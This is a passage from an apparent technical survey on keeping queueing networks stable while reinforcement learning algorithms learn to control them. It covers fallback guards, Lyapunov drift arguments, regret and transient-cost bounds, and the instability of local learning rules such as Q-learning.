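One way to cap every excursion is to let the learner choose actions freely while the queue is short and hand control to the trusted policy above a threshold. With this guard, the trusted policy's Lyapunov function $V$ certifies every policy the learner might try, so each policy doesn't need its own. All the guarded policies agree outside a finite set of states, so $V$ falls there under every one of them. Inside the set, $V$ can rise only by a limited amount if the queue changes by a limited amount per step.

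In the example, if the threshold is 10 jobs, the worst the learner can do below it is serve nobody. The drift argument with $V(x)=2.5x^2$ then bounds the average queue length by about 17.9, while the true worst-case average is 10.75. The operator can prove this bound before learning begins, without knowing anything about the learner. But the guarantee is weak, because a useless learner can hold the queue near the threshold indefinitely.

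RL-QN, the threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues, has a guard of this kind. It works in episodes and defines an inner region of states where every queue is at or below a limit $U$. In episode $k$, it explores with probability $\ell/\sqrt{k}$, for a constant $\ell\le1$, by choosing actions at random in the inner region. If it does not explore, it estimates the transition probabilities of a version of the network whose buffers hold only $U$ jobs, computes the best policy for that estimate and follows it in the inner region. The episode ends after $L\sqrt{k}$ visits to the inner region, for a constant $L$.

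The proof requires a Lyapunov function for each of the two policies, and the constants of the function for the truncated network's optimal policy must not depend on $U$. The learner must also be able to travel between any two states of the truncated network in a time that grows at most polynomially with the distance between them. A close enough estimate of the transition probabilities must yield exactly the same optimal policy as the true probabilities.

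The theorem then takes the form of the template, with the exponentially small chance of an excursion in place of the count. If $\rho^*$ is the optimal average backlog of the real network, the expected average backlog within an episode has a limit of at most

$$\rho^*+O\left(\frac{U^{1+\max\{2\alpha,\gamma\}}}{e^{U}}\right),$$

where the known policy's Lyapunov function grows like the power $\alpha$ of the longest queue and travel times grow like the power $\gamma$ of the distance. With $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma\le4$, the fraction is 21 at $U=5$, 4.5 at $U=10$ and 0.007 at $U=20$, before an unknown constant.

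This bound applies in the limit of later and later episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that, with any desired probability, the learner finds the right inner policy after finitely many episodes, but not how many. They conjecture that the same bound holds for the average over the whole run, but say a proof looks difficult with current techniques. The schedule gives some reason for optimism. Episode $k$ explores with probability $\ell/\sqrt{k}$ and then takes $L\sqrt{k}$ steps in the inner region, so it contributes $\ell L$ exploratory steps there on average, regardless of $k$. A run of $T$ steps has at most $(3T/2L)^{2/3}$ episodes, so exploration in the inner region takes at most order $T^{2/3}$ steps on average. The template suggests a matching cost of exploration plus a permanent gap that shrinks as $U$ grows, but nobody has proved such a bound for RL-QN.

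In simulations, RL-QN works well even with small limits $U$. For one server shared between two queues, the known policy is to serve the longer queue. RL-QN reaches an average backlog of 2.38 with $U=5$ and 2.24 with $U=10$ or $U=20$, and with $U=8$ its backlog is already 23 percent below the known policy's. With ten queues, the known policy averages 7.6 jobs and RL-QN about 6. However, a truncated network with ten queues and a limit of 10 has about 26 billion states. Liu and colleagues avoided solving it directly by using a known theorem that the best policy here always serves the nonempty queue with the highest service rate, so the learner only had to estimate ten numbers.

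### When only the optimal policy has to be stable

Shah, Xie and Xu (2020), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space*, do not require a known stable policy. They argue that training in advance cannot cover an unbounded queue, because finitely many samples leave infinitely many states unseen. In those states, a learner trained in advance falls back on uninformative default values and may serve an empty queue while another one grows. Their learner instead computes a fresh decision in each state it reaches.

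Their main assumption is that the optimal policy satisfies a drift condition, with $V$ falling by at least $\alpha$ per step outside a bounded set and changing by at most $\nu$ in any one step under any action. The learner needs to know neither the policy nor $V$. It only has to choose optimal actions often enough. If the optimal action is unique and the learner misses it with probability $p$, the expected change in $V$ is at most

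$$-(1-p)\alpha+p\nu.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\nu=1$, this is negative as long as the learner errs less than one time in six.

To find good actions, the learner calls a simulator at every step of the real run. From the current state it samples $C$ next states for each action, then $C$ more for each action from each of those, down to depth $H$. It averages the rewards back up the tree and chooses an action at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the highest estimates. The tree takes on the order of $(|A|C)^H$ samples for $|A|$ actions. With two actions, ten samples for each and a depth of five, one decision costs about 3.2 million simulated steps. The requirement grows faster than any power of $1/\alpha$ as the drift weakens. If the optimal value changes smoothly with the state, a modified version brings it down to

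$$O\left(\alpha^{-(2d+4)}\log^{d+1}(1/\alpha)\right)$$

for a state with $d$ dimensions. With two queues, halving the drift still multiplies the work by at least 256.

This exploration does not harm the real system, because the mistakes happen in the simulator. The theorem guarantees stability but does not bound regret. The basic algorithm has a parameter whose right setting depends on the unknown $\alpha$. An adaptive version searches for this setting with statistical tests, and either finds a value that stabilises the system or lets the state grow no faster than $\log^2 t$.

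Shah and colleagues defend the drift assumption by correctly pointing out that every stable policy has a Lyapunov function. But the assumption is about the policy that is optimal for their objective, which discounts future rewards and caps the reward at each step, and that policy need not be stable. Adler and Subramanian (2024), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, call the assumption highly restrictive for this reason. If the reward rises towards its cap as the state grows, the optimal policy will probably push the state upwards as fast as it can. An operator who wants short queues would not choose such a reward, but capping the penalty also causes a problem. The natural penalty is the queue's length, which has no cap, and capping it leaves little difference between the penalties for a very long queue and an even longer one.

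### Learning which system one is in

Adler and Subramanian also allow unbounded costs, but they do not need a simulator. They assume that the real system belongs to a known family, indexed by a parameter $\theta$ such as a vector of service rates. The learner starts with a prior distribution over $\theta$ and can look up the optimal policy for each value. It uses Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode, it draws a value of $\theta$ from its current distribution and follows the optimal policy for that value until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution using what it has observed.

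The measure is Bayesian regret,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(c(x_t,u_t)-J(\theta^*)\bigr)\right],$$

where $J(\theta^*)$ is the best average cost for the true parameter and the expectation also runs over $\theta^*$, drawn from the prior. For $d$ queues whose total can rise by at most $h$ jobs in a step, it is at most of order

$$d\,h^{d}\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A learner with low Bayesian regret can still do badly on a system that its prior considers very unlikely.

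The cost of learning can grow like $\sqrt{T}$ even with infinitely many states, because the system usually visits only a few of them in $T$ steps. The proof bounds the largest state reached in that time, using the fact that a stable queue with geometric drift rarely grows long. The example queue takes about 1.2 million steps on average to go from empty to 14 jobs, and a run ten times as long raises its usual peak by only about 2.7 jobs.

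This depends on a strong stability assumption. Every policy the learner might follow must satisfy geometric drift with the same constants, even when the learner applies the policy for one parameter to a system with another. Suppose one server finishes jobs with probability 0.35 and another with 0.10, jobs arrive with probability 0.15, and the learner does not know which server is which. The optimal policy for one ordering is unstable under the other, so the assumption excludes this family. Adler and Subramanian explain that they need an assumption of this kind because the expected time to recover from an unstable policy can be infinite, which makes $C$ in the template infinite too.

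They check the assumption for two queueing systems. In one, two servers of different speeds share a queue, and the optimal policy uses the slow server only once the queue passes a certain length. In the other, a dispatcher sends each arriving job to one of two queues. Nobody knows the optimal policy for that system in general, so regret is measured against the best rule of a simple form, which sends each job to the queue with the smaller weighted length. The regret bound still holds with this comparison, and a version of it also allows approximately optimal policies.

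### Improving a stable policy step by step

Where would a table of optimal policies come from? Grosof, Maguluri and Srikant (2024), in *Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient for a Family of Infinite-State Queueing MDPs*, offer one answer for systems whose parameters are known. Natural policy gradient is the method on which several popular deep learning algorithms build, including proximal policy optimization. It starts from some policy and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with better long-run consequences:

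$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\beta_x\,Q_k(x,a)\bigr).$$

Here $\beta_x$ is a step size, and $Q_k(x,a)$ is the relative value of action $a$, meaning the total difference in reward that $a$ makes over an unlimited run if the learner follows $\pi_k$ afterwards.

Earlier proofs for finite systems relied on the worst state, which a queue does not have. In the example queue, $g$ is 5 at length 1 and 25,250 at length 100, so a step size that suits short queues would be far too large for long ones. Grosof and colleagues therefore let the step size $\beta_x$ depend on the state. They also start from MaxWeight, a scheduling rule that maximises the sum of queue length times service rate, which gives priority to long queues and fast service. MaxWeight's relative values grow slowly enough with the backlog for the proof to work, and one update changes them only mildly. After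 $n$ updates, the average cost is within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the optimum, so a hundred times as many updates cut the bound on the gap to a tenth.

The updates are not steps of a real run, because the algorithm receives the exact relative value of every action in every one of infinitely many states. Grosof and colleagues explicitly leave sampling error and computation to other work. Murthy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL*, allow errors in the values but require a single Lyapunov function and a single finite set that prove the stability of every policy in the class, so neither theorem is a special case of the other. Murthy and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for queues.

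A guard can supply such a common certificate. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026) let a learned policy with $m$ adjustable parameters schedule jobs while the total backlog is at most $H$. Above $H$, they switch to back-pressure, which extends MaxWeight to networks where a finished job may join another queue. They prove that an exponential Lyapunov function satisfies geometric drift with the same constants for every policy of this form. Their algorithm moves all the parameters slightly in a random direction, compares the average cost of the two policies and keeps the better one, without computing gradients or relative values.

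If the average cost still slopes steeply in the parameters, a random move improves it by a stated amount with probability at least 1/32. Summing these improvements shows that

$$\frac{128\,\Lambda\,m}{\omega\,\epsilon^2}\,\bigl(J_0-J^*\bigr)$$

iterations are enough to make the slope at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\omega$. In this expression $J_0$ is the initial average cost, $J^*$ the best in the class and $\Lambda$ a measure of how sharply the cost can curve. A small slope may mean a local optimum and not the best policy. The bound on $\Lambda$ also contains exponentials in $H$, so a looser guard makes the promise about optimisation much weaker, even though the system stays stable.

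The largest gap between this theorem and a single run is that the theorem assumes the two policies are compared by their exact average costs, which would take unlimited time to measure on a real system. A trial policy also incurs cost while it runs, even if the algorithm then rejects it. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator, on networks of up to 27 queues at 90 percent load, and report that their method beat proximal policy optimization and simple priority rules on the more complex networks.

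### Spare capacity and the worst period

The results so far concern the long run or don't bound the cost during learning. Freund and colleagues bound the temporary rise in queue length. They measure it by the transient cost of learning, which is the largest value that the learner's excess average queue length ever reaches. In their simplest model, one queue has $K$ servers with unknown service rates, and the learner picks one server per step. In each step, a job arrives with probability $\lambda$, and the best server, if picked, finishes a job with probability $\mu^*$. The spare capacity is $\varepsilon=\mu^*-\lambda$. The learner doesn't know in advance which servers can keep up with the arrivals.

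Freund and colleagues show that for any $K$, any $\varepsilon$ and any learning rule, some choice of rates makes the transient cost at least of order $K/\varepsilon$. A rough calculation explains why the bound has this form. A learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to distinguish two servers whose rates differ by about $\varepsilon$, so with $K$ servers it needs about $K/\varepsilon^2$ steps. If the queue grows by about $\varepsilon$ per step during this time, it reaches about $K/\varepsilon$. Since the queue under the optimal policy is of order $1/\varepsilon$, not knowing the rates can increase the average backlog by a factor of about $K$.

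UCB comes close to this limit. At each step it picks the server with the highest plausible rate given the data so far, and its transient cost is at most of order $(K/\varepsilon)\ln(K/\varepsilon)$. The proof needs both bandit theory and a Lyapunov function because each works for only part of the run.

In the early stage, let $R$ be the number of job completions that the learner has lost by choosing servers that are clearly worse than the best. Each lost completion leaves at most one extra job, so the excess queue is at most about $R$. Bandit theory bounds $R$, but the bound keeps growing slowly with time and can't cover an unlimited run. In the later stage the learner has mostly stopped making bad choices and the backlog drains. Clearing $R$ jobs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step costs about $R^2/(2\varepsilon)$ job-steps, by the same square law as before. Spread over $T$ steps, this adds

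$$\frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon T}$$

to the average, which vanishes as $T$ grows. If $R$ is about $K/\varepsilon$, the two estimates cross after about $K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps, and the average never rises much above $K/\varepsilon$. In terms of the template, the learner makes one long excursion at the start, and its regret determines how high the queue climbs.

With five servers and a spare capacity of 0.1, $K/\varepsilon$ is 50 jobs and $K/\varepsilon^2$ is 500 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the spare capacity doubles the backlog and quadruples the time. A few percent more capacity may therefore improve the early period more than a better learning rule would. Freund and colleagues extend the upper bound to several queues and to networks by using UCB's estimates in MaxWeight and back-pressure. The transient backlog from learning still grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, up to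 logarithms, whereas the best earlier bounds for networks grew like $1/\varepsilon^3$.

Their measure takes the expectation first and then the maximum over time. An operator may care more about the expected maximum within a single run, which can be larger because different runs peak at different times. *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* (2026) also bounds this quantity, which grows at most logarithmically with the length of the run when service is random with fixed rates. The total expected regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

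Some of the backlog during learning would build up even if every rate were known. For example, a queue that gains a job with probability 0.25 and loses one with probability 0.25 at each step holds about 560 jobs on average after a million steps, because it has no spare capacity to clear random surpluses. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (Liu, Tan and Xu, 2025) proves lower bounds on backlog for scheduling among parallel queues. It compares each policy with an empty queue rather than with a policy that knows the rates. In the worst system of a given class, the expected backlog under any policy is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps when there is no spare capacity, and at least of order $1/(1-\rho)$ when the load is $\rho<1$.

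For one queue, $1-\rho$ is $\varepsilon/\mu^*$, so the two lower bounds depend on spare capacity in the same way. However, Liu, Tan and Xu bound the whole backlog, while Freund and colleagues bound only the excess over a policy that knows the rates. A learner with a backlog of order $1/\varepsilon$ may have almost no such excess, but experimenting has probably added to a backlog of $K/\varepsilon$.

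### Is it reasonable to know a stable policy?

| Result | What must be stable | What the learner is given | Simulator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RL-QN) | A fallback policy and the optimum of the truncated network | The fallback policy | No | Gap per episode shrinks almost like $e^{-U}$, in the limit |
| Shah and colleagues | The optimal discounted policy | No stable policy | At every step | Stability |
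| Adler and Subramanian | Every candidate policy, across the family | The family, a prior and the optimal policies | No | Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms |
| Grosof and colleagues | MaxWeight, as the starting policy | Exact relative values | Not needed | Gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates |
| Wang and colleagues | Back-pressure above a threshold | Service rates and exact average costs | In the experiments | A small slope, possibly at a local optimum |
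| Freund and colleagues (one queue) | The best server | The list of servers | No | Transient cost of order $K/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |

Liu and colleagues have a good reason for using a known policy in RL-QN. Queueing theorists have found stable rules for server allocation, routing, switching and inventory control, and many of these rules need only the current backlogs. For instance, an operator can specify the rule of always serving the longest connected queue on the first day, without estimating any rates.

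The defence is weaker when the rule depends on system parameters such as service rates. MaxWeight multiplies each queue length by a service rate, and if different servers suit different jobs, wrong rates can send the fast server to the wrong queue. Freund and colleagues therefore describe MaxWeight as a policy that needs the system's parameters, and note that back-pressure also needs the probabilities that finished jobs move to other queues. Wang and colleagues assume known service rates for the same reason. The fallback in RL-QN's routing experiment also depends on such rates. It sends every job along one route, which is stable because jobs arrive at a rate of 0.85 and the route can handle 0.9. If the route could handle only 0.8, the fallback would be unstable, and a learner that did not know the rates could not rule this out beforehand.

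Returning to a stable rule can still leave a large backlog. Liu, Tan and Xu prove that MaxWeight's finite-time backlog can exceed the lowest achievable one by a factor that depends on the servers' capacities. In the earlier calculation, the expected change in the square of the queue length was $-0.4x+0.5$. MaxWeight minimises only the part that grows with the backlog, here $-0.4x$, while LyapOpt, the alternative the paper proposes, minimises the whole expression. In one lopsided deterministic system, MaxWeight's backlog grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for a range of horizons while LyapOpt's stays constant. Using MaxWeight as a guard keeps $C$ finite in the template, but $C$ may be large.

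Sometimes the unknown quantity does not threaten stability. Chadaga and Modiano (2025), in *Drift Plus Optimistic Penalty*, study a network whose controller does not know the transmission cost of each link. Their policy weighs the expected decrease in a Lyapunov function against an optimistic estimate of that cost. A wrong estimate wastes money but need not leave a backlog. The policy's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

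The single-queue results show that a learner can recover without knowing a stable policy, even if the service rates are unknown. The algorithm in *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* starts a recovery phase when the backlog passes a threshold and continues it until the queue is empty. In this phase the learner has no server known to keep the queue stable, and it chooses servers with the bandit algorithm Exp3-IX. Over $n$ steps of recovery, Exp3-IX completes at most about $\sqrt{Kn}$ fewer jobs than the best server would, up to logarithmic factors. The best server would reduce the backlog by about $\varepsilon n$ jobs. Since $\varepsilon n$ eventually outgrows $\sqrt{Kn}$, the queue must empty, and from a modest backlog this takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

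The argument works because a bad choice of server wastes only one step, loses at most one completed job and leaves every server as good as before. In a network, a bad schedule can also leave a later server without jobs, and in a general MDP, a bad action can lead to states where the same actions have different effects. Liu and colleagues leave open how to learn in such systems without a known stable policy. Training on the backlog alone is not a reliable substitute for one. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) trained deep reinforcement learning algorithms online to keep the state close to its target. The state often drifted away under the resulting policies, even though any optimal policy would have been stable.

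## Learning rules that destabilise a controllable system

A learner can destabilise a system even when always taking any one of its actions would keep the system stable. Suppose one server handles two queues, and jobs arrive at each queue at a rate of 1 per minute. While both queues have jobs waiting, the server finishes 1.2 jobs per minute on whichever queue it picks. When one queue is empty, it works on the other and finishes 7 jobs per minute. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) study server-allocation problems of this kind in *On the instability of local learning algorithms*.

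While both queues are busy, 2 jobs arrive per minute and 1.2 leave, so the total grows by 0.8 per minute whichever queue the server picks. While one queue is empty, the total shrinks by 5 per minute. The server can therefore keep up only if one of the queues is empty at least 14 percent of the time.

Always picking queue 1 achieves this. While queue 2 is long, queue 1 gains 1 job per minute and loses 1.2 whenever it has any, so it is empty a sixth of the time. The total then changes on average by

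$$\tfrac56\times0.8-\tfrac16\times5=-\tfrac16$$

jobs per minute. By symmetry, always picking queue 2 is stable too. But if the server tosses a fair coin for each decision, each queue gains 1 job per minute and loses only 0.6.

| Rule while both queues are busy | Change in queue 1 per minute | Change in queue 2 per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve queue 1 | −0.2 | +1 | Stable |
| Always serve queue 2 | +1 | −0.2 | Stable |
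| Toss a fair coin | +0.4 | +0.4 | Both queues grow for ever |

Once both queues have built up, neither is likely to empty again, so the server will probably never work at the fast rate again. If each queue starts with 10 jobs, the chance that either ever empties is about 1 percent.

Each of the two stable rules has its own Lyapunov function. With queue lengths $x$ and $y$, the function $50x+9y$ falls by at least 1 per minute under the first rule, except when both queues are empty. Under the second rule, it rises by 48.2 per minute while both queues are busy. No single function can work for both rules, because it would also prove that the coin toss is stable, which it is not. The system is unstable even when the server usually picks queue 1, if it picks queue 2 in more than 1 decision in 30.

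Ayesta and colleagues connect this effect to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player can win by alternating between two losing games. Here, a mixture of two stable rules is unstable. This matters for learning because a learner often picks actions at random in states it has not visited before.

### Local learning processes

Q-learning is one of the simplest and most widely used learning algorithms. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later costs. When an action takes the system from $x$ to $y$ at cost $c$, the algorithm updates one entry:

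$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\delta)\,Q(x,a)+\delta\left(c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(y,a')\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a step size. It usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes explores by picking at random. With finitely many states and suitable step sizes, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. An unbounded queue always has states that the learner has never visited.

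Ayesta and colleagues define a wider class of algorithms, which they call local learning processes. Such a process stores a number $\beta(x,a)$ for each state and action. In state $x$, it draws an action $a$ with probabilities that depend only on the numbers stored for $x$. The system moves to a state $y$, and the process then changes a single entry:

$$\beta(x,a)\leftarrow\psi\bigl(\beta(x,\cdot),\,\beta(y,\cdot),\,y-x,\,a\bigr).$$

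The update rule $\psi$ can be any function of these quantities. All states start with the same numbers, and every action has a positive probability on the first visit to a state.

Q-learning is a local learning process if the cost of a step depends only on the change in the state. Ayesta and colleagues therefore use the change in the total queue length as the cost. Without discounting, these costs add up to the final total length minus the initial one, so minimising their sum means keeping the final queues short.

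Their main result, Theorem 4.1, concerns two queues and two actions, "red" and "green". One job arrives or leaves at each step, with probabilities that are the same wherever both queues are busy. Always choosing green has to be stable. Let $d_r$ and $d_g$ be the average changes in the two queue lengths under red and green while both queues are busy. The theorem needs a direction, given by a unit vector $l$, in which both actions push the system by at least some $\varrho>0$ per step. It also needs a range of mixtures that make both queues grow, namely those in which the share of red lies between $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. This range must be wide enough that

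$$1-\alpha_1<\varrho-\alpha_0.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner picks red on its first visit to a state. The theorem says that there are numbers $q_0<q_1$ such that every local learning process with $q$ between them is transient, and the proof gives them as

$$q_0=\frac{\alpha_0}{\varrho},\qquad q_1=1-\frac{1-\alpha_1}{\varrho}.$$

Transient means that, for any bounded set of states, there are starting points from which the system may never return to that set. The argument in the proof is for a stronger claim, that the queues grow to infinity with probability 1.

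The discounted cost of such a learner grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the backlog grows by half a job per step forever, its discounted growth is about $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 for $\gamma=0.999$. The cost of always choosing green stays bounded because the backlog settles down, so increases and decreases roughly cancel.

### Why the untrained rule keeps acting

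The theorem holds for every update rule $\psi$ because the learner keeps reaching states where it has not yet updated anything. Suppose first that queue lengths have no lower limit, so they can be negative. Each step moves the system by a distance of 1, and the average progress in the direction $l$ is at least $\varrho$ per step whatever the learner does. To move 1,000 units further in that direction, the system has to enter about 1,000 states for the first time. In the long run, at least a share $\varrho$ of all steps therefore land in new states.

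In those states, the learner picks red with probability $q$. In the states it has seen before, it may have learned to do anything, including always picking the same action. Its overall share of red steps, $\alpha$, must therefore satisfy

$$q\varrho\le\alpha\le1-(1-q)\varrho.$$

If $q$ lies between $q_0$ and $q_1$, this puts $\alpha$ between $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, where both queues grow.

This argument assumes that the learner has a well-defined long-run share of red steps, which is not obvious when its behaviour depends on its whole past. Ayesta and colleagues prove it by looking for steps at which the system reaches a new furthest point in the direction $l$ and never falls back behind it. Every state it visits afterwards is new, so nothing the learner stored earlier affects what it does next. These steps divide the run into independent stretches with the same distribution, apart from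 the first. For the state $X_n$ after $n$ steps, the law of large numbers then gives

$$\frac{X_n}{n}\to\alpha d_r+(1-\alpha)d_g.$$

In the real system, the learner may reach a boundary, where a queue is empty, and benefit from the fast service there. But each time both queues build up, there is a positive chance that neither ever empties again. This eventually happens, after which the boundary has no effect.

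The conditions on $\varrho$ are demanding because the proof assumes the worst case at every state the learner revisits. In the server example with rates 1, 1.2 and 7, $\alpha_0=1/6$, $\alpha_1=5/6$ and $\varrho\approx0.177$. The condition would require 0.167 to be less than 0.010, so the theorem does not apply, even though the coin toss is clearly unstable. The paper's lemma for this example requires only $\alpha_0<\varrho$, which these rates satisfy, but the proof of the theorem requires $2\alpha_0<\varrho$. With rates 1, 1.1 and 12, the theorem applies for $q$ between about 0.44 and 0.56. This range includes $q=0.5$, the value for Q-learning that starts with equal entries and breaks ties at random.

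### What the simulations add

Ayesta and colleagues also simulated a load-balancing problem, in which a dispatcher sends arriving jobs to one of two queues. Jobs arrive at a rate of 1.5. While both queues are busy, queue 1 finishes jobs at a rate of 0.1 and queue 2 at 0.35. When one queue is empty, the other finishes jobs at a rate of 10.8. Green sends 80 percent of jobs to queue 1, so queue 2 is empty a seventh of the time, and queue 1 works at the faster rate during that time. Red sends only 45 percent to queue 1, and both queues grow if the dispatcher always uses it. The theorem covers any learner that picks red on at least a third of its first visits.

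Ayesta and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, starting with empty queues and a table of zeros. They tested four variants of Q-learning, with a constant or a shrinking step size and with either the change in backlog or the backlog itself as the cost. Only the variant with a constant step size and the change in backlog meets the theorem's assumptions. The average backlog kept growing in all four variants, while under green it levelled off. The four curves looked the same, which they take as a sign that the instability occurs more generally than the theorem proves.

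These simulations are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. While both queues are busy, the total backlog grows by 0.54 jobs per step on average, whichever action the learner takes. Any learner that lets both queues build up will therefore produce nearly the same curve, whatever it has learned.

The learners also used a discount factor of 0.1, so a cost two steps ahead counted for only 1 percent of an immediate one. The advantage of green appears only when queue 2 empties, which may be many steps away. A learner that discounts this heavily would have trouble finding the right action even in a finite system. The theorem covers every discount factor, but it doesn't apply to three of the variants, and the simulations don't show how those would behave with a higher discount factor.

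At these service rates, exploration would also have destabilised the system even if learning had worked perfectly. All the learners picked an action at random in 10 percent of steps, so one that had learned to prefer green everywhere would still use red 5 percent of the time, above the stability limit of about 2.8 percent. Queue 2 would then be empty only 6.8 percent of the time instead of 14.3 percent, and queue 1 would grow by about 0.35 jobs per unit of time.

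The theorem does not depend on the simulations, but it does not cover a learner whose initial table favours green strongly enough to push $q$ below $q_0$. Ayesta and colleagues conclude that a good starting rule is essential in an infinite system, and they leave open how to find one. The theorem also excludes learners that generalise, such as neural networks, where an update in one state changes behaviour in others.

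### A Lyapunov term in the cost

Neural networks can fail for a related reason, because they often behave badly in states unlike those in their training data. Pavse and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimization on two queues sharing one server. In the first queue, a job arrives with probability 0.2 per step, and the server finishes a job with probability 0.3 when it serves that queue. In the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The server can also pick an empty queue, which wastes the step. To keep up with arrivals, it has to serve a queue with jobs in it on about 79 percent of steps. When the learner was trained only to minimise queue length, about 40 percent of its actions served an empty queue, so at most 60 percent served a queue with jobs.

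Pavse and colleagues blame noise for the learner's failure to notice these mistakes. Serving the first queue may not shorten it if a new job arrives, and serving an empty queue may change nothing. With 10 jobs in the first queue and none in the second, picking the wrong queue raises the expected length after the next step by only 0.3.

Their remedy is called STOP, short for "stability and optimality". It adds the change in a Lyapunov function $\ell$ to the cost of each step:

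$$c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\ell(s_{t+1})-\ell(s_t).$$

STOP defines $\ell$ as the sum of the queue lengths, each raised to a power between 1 and 5. With a power of 2, serving the first queue in the example changes its contribution to $\ell$ by about −1.6 on average, while serving the empty queue lets the first queue's contribution rise by 4.2. STOP also compresses the queue lengths before they enter the network, for example by replacing $x$ with $\ln(1+x)$. This turns lengths of 10 and 10,000 into 2.4 and 9.2, so the input from a very long queue is closer to those the network has already seen.

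The added terms cancel in a long sum, except at its two ends. Pavse and colleagues use this to prove that

$$J_S(\pi)=J(\pi)+\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(s_{T+1})]}{T},$$

where $J$ is the original average cost of a policy $\pi$ and $J_S$ the average with the added term. If the expected value of $\ell$ stays bounded under every optimal policy, the two costs have the same optimal policies. The proof shows that STOP pursues the right goal, but it does not bound the backlog during learning or guarantee that the learner ever reaches a stable policy.

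Because the terms cancel, the addition does not change which action is truly better in the long run under a stable policy, so any benefit must come from better estimates on short stretches of data. Pavse and colleagues measured this before the first policy update, using batches of 128 steps. On a normalised scale where positive values mark an action as worse than average, wasteful actions scored 0.09 with the original cost and 0.25 with either a linear or a quadratic $\ell$.

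With the quadratic term, the learner soon stopped serving empty queues. After 100,000 steps, it kept the total backlog at 20 or less with probability 0.95, while the learner without the term never had a backlog that small. The full method did about as well as MaxWeight or better in four of six queueing problems, even though MaxWeight uses the true service rates. The standard learner was unstable in all six. In one problem with very high load, every method was unstable, including STOP.

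Both the state compression and the Lyapunov term in STOP seem necessary. Compression alone did not stabilise a harder version of the two-queue problem, and the Lyapunov term alone did much worse than the combination. The results also depend on the power in $\ell$. A power of 3 worked reasonably well on all the problems, but powers of 1 and 5 did well on only two or three. Researchers can compare seven powers in a simulator, but an operator with one real system has to choose one before the run begins.

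Theorem 4.1 suggests why the Lyapunov term may not be enough by itself. With a power of 1, the term is the change in total queue length, which is the cost in Ayesta and colleagues' theorem. A table-based Q-learner that minimises this term can therefore still be transient. STOP's neural network could avoid this because it generalises to states it has never visited, but nobody has proved that it generalises correctly.

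### Handing large queues to a known policy

Wigmore and colleagues let the neural network act only in a finite "learning region" that excludes very long queues. Everywhere else, their intervention-assisted policy switches to a known stable policy $\pi_0$. It therefore has a stable rule for states it has never seen, which the learners in Theorem 4.1 lack.

The stability proof for this remedy uses the known policy's Lyapunov function, as with the guard in RL-QN, and holds for every version of the network provided that the learning region is finite. In the opening example, the server could always pick queue 1 once the total backlog passed 50 jobs. This fallback is safe only because the fast service rate is 7, and it would be unstable if the rate were below 6.

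The network also has to learn from a run that it only partly controls. Let $I(s)$ be 1 where the known policy acts and 0 in the learning region. Wigmore and colleagues show that the average cost $\eta$ of the combined policy $\pi_I$ changes with the network's parameters $\theta$ as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\eta(\pi_I)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-I(s))\,Q^{\pi_I}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

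The factor $1-I(s)$ removes the steps in which the known policy acted, since the network did not choose those actions. But $Q^{\pi_I}$, the relative value of an action, includes all later costs under the combined policy. If an action in the learning region leads to a long period under the known policy, the network still learns that the action led to high costs.

To choose the learning region, the method first runs the known policy alone and estimates the backlog above which the policy's Lyapunov function falls on average. On a network with four users, this threshold was 44 jobs without smoothing and 22 after smoothing. An error in the threshold slows learning or makes queues longer, but any finite threshold preserves stability.

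Wigmore and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four networks, with five runs each and no resets. Without interventions, a version of proximal policy optimization stabilised only the smallest network, as did choosing actions at random. This fits Ayesta and colleagues' result that the starting rule can determine the outcome, though Wigmore and colleagues' learners were not local.

Wigmore and colleagues' variant of STOP also failed on the three larger networks and stabilised the smallest in only three of five runs. This conflicts with Pavse and colleagues' results, but the comparison isn't quite fair to STOP because Wigmore and colleagues had modified the algorithm and tuned its settings only on the smallest network. Still, an operator would also have to choose settings for an unfamiliar system, so STOP's success elsewhere is weak evidence that it would stabilise that system.

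With interventions, the average backlog over the whole run, including the learning period, was lower than under MaxWeight or back-pressure in all four networks. The more cautious of the two algorithms, a version of proximal policy optimization, took about 100,000 steps to overtake the known policy in two of the networks and about 300,000 in the other two.

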